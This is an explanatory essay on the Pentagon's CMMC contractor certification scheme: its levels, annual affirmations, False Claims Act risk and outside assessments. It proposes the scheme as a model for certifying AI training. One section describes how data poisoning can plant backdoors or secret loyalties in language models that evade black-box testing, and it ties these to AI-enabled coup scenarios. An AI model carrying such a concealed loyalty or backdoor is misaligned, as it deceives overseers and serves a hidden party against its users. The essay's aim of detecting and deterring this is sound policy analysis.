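# The Pentagon's CMMC programme as a model for certifying how AI systems were trained

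## CMMC and the problem of hidden changes to AI models

The US Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check that its contractors protect sensitive information on their own computer systems. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Each contract involving such information specifies one of three security levels, which a company must reach before it can win the contract. Depending on the level, the company assesses itself, hires a certified outside firm to assess it, or is assessed by the government. At every level, a senior person in the company affirms each year that it meets the requirements. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

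CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is material, other than simple payment details, that the government gives a contractor or a contractor produces for the government under a contract, and that the government does not intend to publish. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is more sensitive. It is information that the government creates or holds, or that a company creates or holds for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect with safeguards or limits on distribution. An engineering drawing of an aircraft part might qualify. An executive order created the category in November 2010. Before that, agencies used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established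 the present scheme.

### Why the department stopped relying on promises

Most of the security rules that CMMC checks are older than CMMC. Since 2016 the federal government has required every company that handles federal contract information to apply 15 basic security measures, and the Defense Department has required those that handle CUI to apply 110. The 110 come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cover, for example, who may log in and how, how a company protects removable media, and how it responds to an intrusion. Each contractor had to write a plan describing how it met every requirement. One that fell short could write a second plan for closing the gaps, but the standard set no deadline for closing them. The department relied mainly on bidders' own statements as proof that they met the requirements.

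In 2019, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, the department's internal watchdog tested that arrangement in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. They set 17 aside because the contract had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government systems, and examined the other nine. They found deficiencies at those nine in basic measures such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and fixing known vulnerabilities. They concluded that contractors "did not consistently implement" the required measures.

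The nine companies came from a nonstatistical sample, so they cannot give a failure rate for the whole industry. The audit's findings about the department itself were arguably more damaging. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved CUI. The department therefore could not tell whether contractors were protecting its information, and it had reason to doubt that they were, because 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018.

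The department announced CMMC the same year, saying it aimed to move away from "self-attestation". Congress then passed section 1648 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020, the yearly defence policy law, which directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a consistent framework for the cybersecurity of the defence industry. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, still lists that section as the programme's legal authority, along with a general statute on departmental regulations.

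The first version took effect on 30 November 2020 through an interim rule, with a five-year phase-in, and drew about 750 public comments. Companies objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and especially the cost of independent assessments. These burdens fell hardest on small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the industry. The department began an internal review in March 2021 and announced a simpler programme that November. The revision cut the levels from five to three and allowed more self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The programme therefore kept much of the self-attestation it was meant to move away from.

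Turning the simpler programme into binding law took four more years and two rules. The first, 32 CFR Part 170, sets out the levels, the assessments and the duties of everyone involved. The department published it on 15 October 2024, and it took effect on 16 December 2024. Only the second rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), put CMMC into contracts. It appeared on 10 September 2025 and took effect on 10 November 2025. Under it, contracting officers must look up each bidder in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the government database of assessment results and affirmations. They may not award the contract to a bidder whose entry does not show a current status at the required level.

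The Defense Department already had its own assessors, but it brought in private ones mostly because of the number of organisations to be assessed. The department's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) had examined 357 organisations by the time of the 2024 rule. In that rule, the department estimated that 8,350 medium and large organisations would need an outside assessment. Part 170 describes the programme as a practical way to carry out assessments in the necessary volume.

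### The three levels and the timetable

CMMC adds no new security measures at its first two levels. Level 1 checks the 15 measures for federal contract information, and Level 2 checks the 110 for CUI. Level 3 adds 24 measures from a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, meant to resist skilled, well-funded attackers who persist over long periods. The outside firms that assess contractors at Level 2 are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations, or C3PAOs.

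| Level | Information protected | Security requirements | Who assesses | How often | Affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor | Every year | Every year |
| 2 (self-assessed) | CUI | 110 | The contractor | Every 3 years | After each assessment and every year |
| 2 (certified) | CUI | 110 | A C3PAO | Every 3 years | After each assessment and every year |
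| 3 | CUI in the most critical programmes | 110 plus 24 | DIBCAC, once a C3PAO has certified the 110 | Every 3 years | After each assessment and every year, separately for Levels 2 and 3 |

The split within Level 2 matters most for what follows, because the two rows contain the same 110 requirements and differ only in who checks them. According to GAO, the split depends on the kind of CUI involved, and a company that handles defence-related CUI may not assess itself. Under the regulation, the officials who run the purchase choose between the two, based on factors such as how critical the mission is and how much harm a leak would do.

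At Level 1, a company must meet all 15 requirements. At Levels 2 and 3, a company that scores at least 80 per cent of the maximum and meets certain critical requirements receives a conditional status that allows it to win a contract. It then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps and pass a second assessment. If it fails to affirm its compliance in any year, its status lapses.

The requirements also apply to subcontractors. A subcontractor that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO if the prime contractor is certified at Level 2 or Level 3. The programme does not cover purchases made up only of commercial off-the-shelf products, and senior acquisition officials can waive its requirements in limited circumstances.

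The department planned to introduce these requirements in four phases, a year apart, partly to give the new assessors time to train. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and introduced self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, was to make C3PAO certification a condition of award for contracts that call for it. Phase 3 was to add Level 3, and Phase 4, in November 2028, was to extend the requirements to every applicable contract, including further option periods on older ones. The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, and according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the programme may for now require only self-assessments.

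### How someone could plant a behaviour in an AI model

The Inspector General complained that the government depended on something inside its suppliers' systems that it could not check. Buyers of AI models are in a similar position, and what they want to check is harder to see.

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the parameters through training rather than by hand. A program gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Training usually happens in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. In later stages, developers use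 smaller and more carefully chosen material to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and so on. The finished model's behaviour therefore depends on the data, code and settings used at every stage, and on everyone who was able to change them.

Data poisoning exploits that dependence by placing material in a model's training data to change what the model learns. The poisoner may be an employee of the developer or an outsider who publishes text where the developer is likely to collect it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a behaviour during pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

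A poisoner can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. Anyone who knows the phrase can use the flaw, while the model appears to everyone else to write good code.

A hidden loyalty is broader than a backdoor. A model with one is disposed to serve a particular person or group while concealing that it does so. Lamerton and Roger, who use the term "secret loyalty", distinguish the two by how much the person planting them must specify in advance. A standard backdoor ties one fixed trigger to one fixed response, whereas a model with a hidden loyalty may act under many conditions and in ways that nobody specified, so long as the result favours the person it serves. For instance, a loyal model that helps to draft intelligence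 summaries might play down a report that embarrasses that person, and one that works on software might leave that person a way into it. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and loyalties on a spectrum, with a "narrow" loyalty, which favours one person but only under a specific condition, somewhere in the middle.

Concern about hidden loyalties comes largely from work on how a small group might seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that anyone who wants to take power illegally has so far needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. If AI systems take over much of that work, refusal becomes a weaker check, and it matters a great deal whose instructions the systems really follow. The paper treats secret loyalties as one of the main risk factors because a government could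 install AI systems throughout its institutions without knowing whom they served. The argument concerns systems more capable and more widely trusted than those of 2025, and nobody has shown that a deployed model contains a secret loyalty. But a government that waited for a proven case before checking would be in the same position as the contracting offices in 2019.

A government can learn little about whom a model favours by reading its parameters before purchase. An expert can go through an ordinary program's source code and work out what each line is for, but a trained model consists of billions of numbers, and a loyalty may be spread across a great many of them. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have recovered some hidden objectives under controlled conditions, but that work requires access to the parameters, which customers who use a model over the internet do not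 normally have.

Testing from outside is difficult for a different reason. A tester can try thousands of inputs, but the possible inputs are practically endless, and a planted behaviour is designed to appear on almost none of them. When Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in openly available models, testers who could only send the models text and read the replies rarely found it, although screening the training data did identify poisoned examples. An honest model and a well-concealed disloyal one would both be expected to behave well in a test, so good behaviour does little to tell them apart.

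That leaves the model's history: what data went into it, who could alter the data or the code, and whether anyone kept a record that others can trust. The developer knows most of this and the buyer knows very little. The situation closely resembles that of contractors' networks before CMMC, and Congress has already ordered the Defense Department to build a security framework for AI as an extension of CMMC. But an assessor can check whether a company uses multifactor authentication by asking someone to log in. It is harder to check that nobody has planted a hidden loyalty in a model, because that means showing that something is absent from an object no one can fully read. Can self-assessment, a yearly affirmation by a senior official and assessment by outsiders support claims about how an AI model was trained, and can they support the claim that it has no hidden loyalty?

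## What the senior official affirms, and at what risk

The July 2026 suspension left self-assessment and the yearly affirmation in place, according to Mondaq's *DoW Pauses CMMC Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Most contractors therefore now give the government a score they calculated themselves and a senior official's affirmation that it is correct.

### What the official signs, and when

Section 170.4 of the CMMC regulation defines the affirming official as a senior-level representative from within the company who is responsible for ensuring that it complies with CMMC and has the authority to affirm that it continues to do so. The words "from within" rule out an outside consultant, even one who wrote the whole security plan. The definition names no job title, so a chief executive, a head of information technology or the owner of a small machine shop could qualify. It does not require the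 official to have technical knowledge or to inspect the systems personally.

Section 170.22 requires the statement to include the official's name, title and contact details, and to attest that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of all applicable CMMC security requirements" on every system within the scope of the assessment. Smithers' *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says* reproduces the slightly different wording on the official's screen, which states that the named official has reviewed and approved the submission and attests that the systems are compliant.

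In comments on the draft contract rule, the Defense Cybersecurity Group objected to officials "swearing to continuous compliance into an unknowable future", possibly at their own legal risk. But an official can affirm compliance even if the network has some weaknesses. If a company discovers a flaw after its assessment, such as a missing software patch, it can record the flaw in a plan, work on the repair and still count the requirement as met. It can also count the requirement as met for equipment that nobody can fully secure, such as some medical devices, as long as its security plan describes that equipment.

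Filing an affirmation takes a few clicks. An employee can enter a self-assessment in SPRS and forward it to the official by email, according to SPRS's *CMMC Quick Entry Guide* (2025). For a Level 2 self-assessment, the database accepts an affirmation only if the score is at least 88 out of a maximum of 110. The official then reads the statement, ticks a box to certify it and clicks "Affirm", steps that SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Level 1 Self-Assessment Tutorial* describes for Level 1, the lowest level.

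An affirmation falls due at several points:

- when the company reaches a conditional status, with some gaps still open
- when a second assessment confirms that it has closed those gaps
- when it reaches a final status
- every year after that

The "Affirm" button reappears 60 days before each yearly deadline, according to SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial*, and the status expires after three years. Each system that handles protected information needs its own affirmation. The department's experts guessed that contractors have five such systems on average, so a typical official might sign five statements a year. Level 3 calls for two affirmations because C3PAOs and DIBCAC check different requirements. Subcontractors must affirm too, and a prime contractor has to make sure they have done so before it hires them. It cannot look them up in SPRS, so it has to rely on what they choose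 to show it.

A company whose official misses the yearly deadline risks losing existing work as well as new awards, because contracting officers may not exercise an option on a contract or extend it without a current status. The government can spot a missing affirmation much more easily than a false one, because section 170.22 commits the department only to checking that the official submitted the statement. DIBCAC can examine a company later, and its findings override the company's own, but it has examined only a small fraction of the industry.

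### Two choices in the contract rule

When the Department of Defense completed the contract rule in 2025, it replaced the draft's term for the signer, "senior company official", with "affirming official", to match the CMMC regulation. In practice this changes little, because the regulation still calls for a senior person. But it does tie the signature to responsibility for compliance rather than to rank alone, so a chief executive who has given that responsibility to a deputy can apparently let the deputy sign.

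The other, more important change was that the department dropped a proposed notification duty. Under the draft, a contractor would have had to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any lapse in information security or any change in its CMMC status. Several companies asked what counted as a lapse, and others pointed out that a separate clause already required them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department reasoned that incident reports and the annual affirmation would provide ongoing protection.

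A company can fall out of compliance between affirmations without having to report it. If an official affirms compliance in January and the company switches off multifactor authentication in March, there is no incident to report unless someone breaks in. The contract defines a "current" affirmation as one less than a year old with no change in compliance since, so the January affirmation is in principle no longer current. But SPRS still displays it, and the contracting officer has no way of knowing that anything has changed. The matter may not come up until the following January, when the official must get the problem fixed, let the status lapse or make a false statement. The department therefore relies partly on affirmations to warn it of problems, although they come only once a year and from the party with most to lose by giving a warning.

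### What makes a false affirmation dangerous to sign

According to Smithers, the statement in SPRS ends with a warning to the official that misrepresenting the company's status may lead to criminal prosecution, including under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, and to civil liability under the False Claims Act.

Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. The maximum sentence is ordinarily five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the signer knew the statement was false, so an official who is honestly mistaken commits no crime.

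The False Claims Act covers more people. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The government needs to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and it does not have to prove any intent to defraud. "Knowingly" covers three states of mind:

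- *Actual knowledge.* The official knows that the company has no multifactor authentication and affirms anyway.
- *Deliberate ignorance.* The official suspects a problem and tells the security manager not to put it in writing.
- *Reckless disregard.* The official is aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false and signs without looking into it.

Ordinary carelessness is not enough for liability under the False Claims Act. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what the defendant believed at the time, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. An official who thought the statement was false is therefore not protected if a lawyer later finds a reading of the rules under which it was true. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision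 to pay. CMMC makes the affirmation a condition of award, which helps the government show materiality but is not enough to prove it.

Companies face this risk even when nobody has stolen anything. In November 2026 ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The risk to the person who signs is less certain. Section 1001 applies to the individual who makes a false statement, and the False Claims Act applies to "any person", which includes individuals. The government has used the Act against an individual over cybersecurity at least once. In 2023 a small web company, Jelly Bean Communications Design, and its manager together paid about $294,000 to settle allegations that they had left a children's health insurance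 website insecure. But the manager was the company's only employee, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to an executive at a large contractor.

Firms that sell compliance services tend to put the danger more strongly. Giordano (2026) asserts that the signed text alone is enough to make an individual liable. That leaves out most of what the government would have to prove, including that the statement was false, that the signer knew it in one of the three senses, and that it mattered to a claim for money. Trout's *The Affirming Official's False Claims Act Risk in CMMC* is closer to the statute in warning that a false affirmation *can* expose both the signer and the company to liability. Holland & Knight's *CMMC Affirmation Trap* makes the narrower point that each yearly affirmation gives a company a new chance to incur liability. CMMC has been in contracts only since November 2025, too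 short a time for the courts to have worked out what an affirming official personally owes.

The signer's risk also depends on whether anyone else has checked the company. Lyskawa (2025), in *DOD's Cybersecurity Rule May Help Fend Off FCA Claims*, reported that outside assessments could help contractors defend themselves against False Claims Act (FCA) claims, presumably because it is hard to call an official reckless for believing an independent assessor. After the department suspended those assessments, Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argued that the pause could increase the risk of such claims. If they are right, the suspension saved contractors the cost of an assessment but put their officials at greater legal risk.

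### Warranties, assessments and company accounts

An affirmation differs from a warranty in who bears the risk of an honest mistake. A seller who gives a warranty promises that something is true and pays if it is not, whatever the seller knew, so the risk moves from the buyer to the seller. Under the False Claims Act, the signer of an affirmation is not liable for an honest mistake. The government may still have ordinary contractual remedies against the company, but these come from the company's separate agreement to maintain its CMMC status, not from the signature.

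An assessor examines systems and produces evidence, while an official who affirms takes responsibility for evidence that already exists. Some companies told the Department of Defense that a yearly affirmation would in effect force them to carry out a yearly assessment, and asked it to drop the affirmation. The department refused and denied that the two were equivalent. It was formally right, since at Levels 2 and 3 the regulation requires a new assessment only every three years. But an official who signs in the second year without asking anyone anything comes close to reckless disregard under the False Claims Act. The pressure to check each year therefore comes mostly from that Act, and the official decides how much checking is enough.

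The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have evaluated internal controls and told the auditors about any fraud involving management. Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful.

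A CMMC affirmation is cruder, with one signer instead of two and no qualifier such as "based on my knowledge". The signer does not report on the company's controls over its own managers, and Congress has set no special penalty for a false affirmation. The biggest difference is that an outside auditor examines a large listed company's accounts every year, whereas most CMMC affirmations now rest on the company's own assessment.

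There is a fair amount of research on whether making officers sign changed what companies reported. The earliest evidence comes from an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, issued in June 2002, a month before the Act. It required the top two officers of nearly 1,000 of the largest companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies that had to comply and found that the shares of those that certified early rose around that time. Investors may have learned more from a signature at a bank because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to understand. But share prices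 reflect what investors believed, so neither result shows that the accounts became more accurate.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined companies' accounts and found that managers' use of convenient accounting estimates to flatter profits grew until 2002 and then declined. Over the same years, though, managers did more to reach their targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which auditors find much harder to object to. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that the quality of reporting seemed to have risen, but that the evidence that the Act had caused the rise was weak. The effect of the signatures is very hard to isolate because Congress also created a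 regulator for auditors and made companies test their internal controls.

I think certification probably made broadly honest managers more careful, and it may have helped push some manipulation into places where auditors were less likely to object.

### Three officials sign for an AI model

Software suppliers have already signed a federal form about how they develop their products. A similar form for AI could require an official at the developer to affirm every year that nobody has planted a hidden loyalty in its model. A buyer could not tell from the signature whether the official had checked, had no way of knowing, or was lying.

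In the first case, the official has checked and her statement is correct. Before signing, she had her staff compare the training data with the list the company had approved, find out who had been able to change the data, and explain every unexpected alteration. The buyer benefits from that work, which she might not have ordered without a statement to sign. This is the effect that the research on company accounts makes most plausible. The signature alone gives the buyer little further evidence, because it does not show what she did.

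Her statement may also go out of date quickly. Holland & Knight (2024) advised that, under CMMC, an official whose system has changed should seek a new assessment instead of affirming. The department requires a new assessment only for significant changes to a network's design or boundary, such as a merger, and leaves smaller ones to the yearly affirmation. But developers may retrain a model several times a year, and even a small change can matter a lot. Lamerton and Roger, for example, planted the narrow loyalty in models that other people had already trained. A yearly statement would have to identify the exact version of the model it covered, and the official would have to make a new statement for each new version.

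An honest official's staff may be unable to tell whether anyone altered the model, perhaps because the company kept poor records of its training data or because too many people could edit them. Defence contractors have a milder form of this problem. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

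If the model contains a loyalty, the official's liability depends on what he knew. If his staff assured him that all was well and he had no reason to doubt them, he did not know his statement was false. He is then not liable under the False Claims Act, and the buyer is left with a sincere but worthless assurance. If his staff told him that they could not tell and he signed without qualification, the government could argue that he showed reckless disregard. If he deliberately avoided asking, it could argue deliberate ignorance. But if the model contains no loyalty, his statement about it was true, and he is not liable under the Act even if he had no basis for making it.

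An official who understands this will want to affirm something more modest, such as that staff examined certain records and found no unexplained changes. Section 170.22 does not allow that, because the official must attest that the company meets all the requirements. The rule is workable for networks, where a company willing to spend the money can usually find out whether it meets a requirement. With hidden loyalties, careful officials might refuse to sign a statement they could not support. Buyers would then lose some of the most scrupulous developers and be left with some whose officials signed carelessly.

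The affirmation is weakest when the official ordered the loyalty. Someone prepared to corrupt a model that a government relies on would probably also make a false statement about it. If the aim is to seize power, as in the scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, success could put the prosecutors under the signer's control. The definition of an affirming official makes this worse, because it calls for a senior insider with authority, and such people are also the best placed to order such a change. A chief executive who wanted to avoid lying could leave the signing to a deputy who didn't know about the loyalty.

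A buyer would learn little from a signature if most dishonest officials were willing to sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 models contain a loyalty ordered by the official asked to sign. Every honest official signs, and so do nine in ten of the dishonest ones. About 1.8 in 100 of the signed models would still contain a loyalty. To bring that down to about 0.2 in 100, nine in ten of the dishonest officials would have to refuse to sign.

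The penalties would probably not persuade them, because a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. Suppose a false affirmation would cost a company $300 million. If investigators had a one-in-three chance of discovering that the company had no multifactor authentication, the expected cost of lying about it would be $100 million. If they had a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovering a hidden loyalty, the expected cost would be $3 million, which a company might accept as a cost of doing business.

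An early Sarbanes-Oxley case shows how hard it can be to hold the person at the top responsible, even after a fraud is discovered. HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. In 2003 Richard Scrushy, its former head, became the first chief executive charged with falsely certifying accounts under the Act. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified that Scrushy had directed it. He denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

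The duty to sign did affect people further down the company. Weston Smith, then the finance chief, balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002 but gave in, and the following March he went to federal prosecutors. An AI developer's leader would probably also need help to plant a loyalty in a model, at least from someone able to change the training data or code. A requirement to affirm gives such people a chance to refuse. It also gives prosecutors a clear offence to charge, which could help because training a model to favour someone may not in itself be a crime. Proof that the signer ordered the loyalty would also show that they knew the statement was false.

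Much therefore depends on whether someone inside speaks up. The False Claims Act encourages this by letting private individuals sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15 and 30 per cent of what it recovers. Most federal trial judges have rejected the argument that such suits are unconstitutional, but one in Florida accepted it, and three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). If the courts ended these suits, an engineer who knew about a hidden loyalty could still report it, but could not sue or receive a share of the money to make up for a lost career.

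## How certified outside assessors check a contractor

In a C3PAO assessment, people from outside the company examine its systems and report each result to a Defense Department database, which gives the government evidence that does not depend on the company official's affirmation. The department has suspended the requirement for these assessments, but the regulation still sets out how they work.

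### A Level 2 assessment from start to finish

Assessors follow a procedural guide from The Cyber AB, the private non-profit body that authorizes C3PAOs. Before the assessment begins, the C3PAO confirms which organisation it is assessing, outlines the work, deals with any conflicts of interest and signs a contract with the company, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural Guide in December* (2025). The assessment then has four phases, from preparation to issuing a certificate. KLC Consulting's *C3PAO CMMC Assessment Services*, a sales page from one C3PAO, gives a timeline of 12 weeks.

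A machine shop that makes aircraft brackets from drawings marked as CUI, for example, must specify the scope of its assessment before the assessment begins. The scope is the set of equipment that the assessors will examine. The regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR, sorts equipment into five categories.

| Category | Example in the machine shop | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | The server that stores the drawings | Check all Level 2 requirements |
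| Security protection assets | The firewall | Check the requirements relevant to its function |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Office laptops that could open the drawings but, under company policy, should not | Read the security plan, and make a limited check if something raises questions |
| Specialized assets | A computer-controlled milling machine that nobody can fully secure | Read the security plan |
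| Out-of-scope assets | A payroll computer on a separate network | Nothing, but the shop must be ready to justify leaving it out |

Each machine that handles CUI adds work and cost, so the shop has good reason to keep the scope small. The laptops are probably the weakest point. If the security plan describes them well enough, the assessors do not normally test them, and any limited check must not materially lengthen the assessment or raise its price. An employee who ignores the policy and copies a drawing to a laptop may therefore put CUI on a machine that no outsider has examined.

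If the shop hires a company to run its computers and that company handles CUI, the assessors examine the hired services along with the shop's own systems. A cloud service that stores CUI must instead meet the moderate security level of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, or an equivalent. The Cyber AB complained in its *Press Releases* (2026) that companies have to work out for themselves, with too little guidance, whether a supplier counts as a cloud service.

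Once the scope is fixed, the assessors turn to the 110 requirements, which fall into 14 families, according to *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the Defense Department's Chief Information Officer. Most requirements are too broad to check in one step, so a companion document, NIST SP 800-171A, breaks the 110 into 320 assessment objectives, each a short statement that is either true of the company or not. The requirement for multifactor authentication, for example, has four objectives. The company must have identified its privileged accounts, those that can change how a system works. It must also use multifactor authentication for direct logins to privileged accounts, network logins to privileged accounts, and network logins to ordinary accounts.

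Assessors gather evidence by examining documents and other records, interviewing staff and observing what people and systems do, according to OMB.report's *CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments*. For multifactor authentication, an assessor might read the contractor's list of privileged accounts, ask the IT manager how new employees get access, and watch a clerk log in. Each method can expose a gap that the others would miss. If the clerk gets in with only a password, the contractor has not met the multifactor authentication objective, even though its written policy may be excellent and the IT manager may believe that everyone follows it.

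Each requirement receives one of three findings:

- *Met*, if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective. Policies must be final and approved, so a draft written the week before does not count.
- *Not met*, if the company fails even one objective. The assessor must write down why the evidence fell short.
- *Not applicable*, if the requirement has nothing to apply to, such as a rule about public systems at a company that has none. This scores the same as met.

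The company can have a finding of "not met" changed during the assessment or in the 10 business days afterwards. It must provide additional evidence that it meets the requirement, the change must not weaken anything already marked as met, and the C3PAO must not yet have delivered its report. The lead assessor and the team then present the results at a closing meeting, according to A-LIGN's *Breaking Down the CMMC Assessment Process*, and the company receives its certificate if it has passed.

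### How the scoring works

A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement that it has not met, under the rules in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. The size of the deduction depends on how much harm the gap could do:

- 5 points if it could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, as when a company does not fix known flaws
- 3 points if its effect is specific and confined, as when employees have more access than their jobs require
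- 1 point if its effect is limited or indirect, as when screens do not lock after a period without use

Two requirements allow partial credit. A company loses 5 points if it has no multifactor authentication, but 3 if it has introduced it only for remote and privileged users. It loses 5 points if it does not encrypt CUI, but 3 if it encrypts with a product that lacks validation under the federal standard. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a company that met none of the requirements would in principle score minus 203. In practice it would receive no score, because one of the requirements is an up-to-date security plan, and assessors cannot complete an assessment without one.

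A company that scores 110 receives a final status. For a conditional status, it must score at least 88, or 80 per cent, and each requirement it has not yet met must be worth 1 point. The only exception is the 3-point encryption gap, which may also remain open. The company must still have met certain 1-point requirements, including those on escorting visitors and logging who enters the building.

Suppose the machine shop encrypts its drawings with an unvalidated product, does not lock idle screens and lets staff reuse old passwords. It loses 3 points for the encryption and 1 for each of the other gaps, scores 105 and receives a conditional status. A rival shop meets every requirement except that its office staff log in with only a password. It loses 3 points and scores 107, but it receives no status, because multifactor authentication is not among the items a company may leave open. A third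 company could have the encryption gap and 19 permitted 1-point gaps and still receive a conditional status with exactly 88. A buyer who saw only the scores would rank the rival shop first, although it is the only one of the three that did not pass.

The machine shop then has 180 days to close its three gaps. A C3PAO must reassess the unmet requirements and post the results within the same period, so the shop has to finish its repairs some time before the deadline. If the shop misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. It cannot win new contracts that require the status until it earns that status again, and the government can pursue the usual contractual remedies on its existing work.

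### What happens to the evidence

Because the company's documents are proprietary, the assessors leave them with the company. For six years, the company must keep everything used as evidence, and the C3PAO must keep its own working papers.

A company that later comes under investigation might alter its old records to look better. To make such changes detectable, the company must run each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. The Defense Department supplies a tool that does this with a standard function called SHA-256. The C3PAO uploads the file names, the strings and the name of the function to eMASS, the department's assessment database. An investigator can run the calculation again years later to check whether the file has changed.

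A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the assessment, but not that the file was accurate to begin with. The company does the hashing itself, so the assessors need to check that the listed files are the ones they read. Interviews and observed log-ins leave no company file to hash, so a later investigator would have to rely on the assessors' notes.

### Who checks the assessors

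The Defense Department has built several layers of supervision above the C3PAOs, the firms that issue the certificates. The Cyber AB authorizes them. The department's CMMC programme office monitors The Cyber AB, can review its decisions and can look into alleged conflicts of interest, according to eCFR's *CMMC PMO*. A separate organisation, the professional association ISACA, trains, examines and certifies individual assessors. It took over that role from a subsidiary of The Cyber AB, in a transfer that The Cyber AB announced in December 2025, according to GAO.

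C3PAOs learn a lot about defence contractors' weaknesses, which makes them attractive targets for spies. Before a C3PAO can certify anyone, DIBCAC must assess its network against the same 110 requirements, under the rules in eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also reviews the firm for foreign ownership or influence. Everyone involved in assessments must pass a government background investigation or an equivalent. The Cyber AB has acknowledged that some candidate firms failed their DIBCAC assessment.

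DIBCAC's assessment shows that a C3PAO can keep information safe, while the Cyber AB is responsible for checking that the firm judges other companies accurately. The Cyber AB applies ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard on the competence and impartiality of inspection bodies. A C3PAO has 27 months after its authorization to meet the standard in full, and it can issue certificates in the meantime. The Cyber AB was itself given 24 months from the department's approval to meet the corresponding standard for accreditation bodies and pass a review by its peers abroad. Both can therefore operate for about two years before anyone has fully confirmed that they meet their standards.

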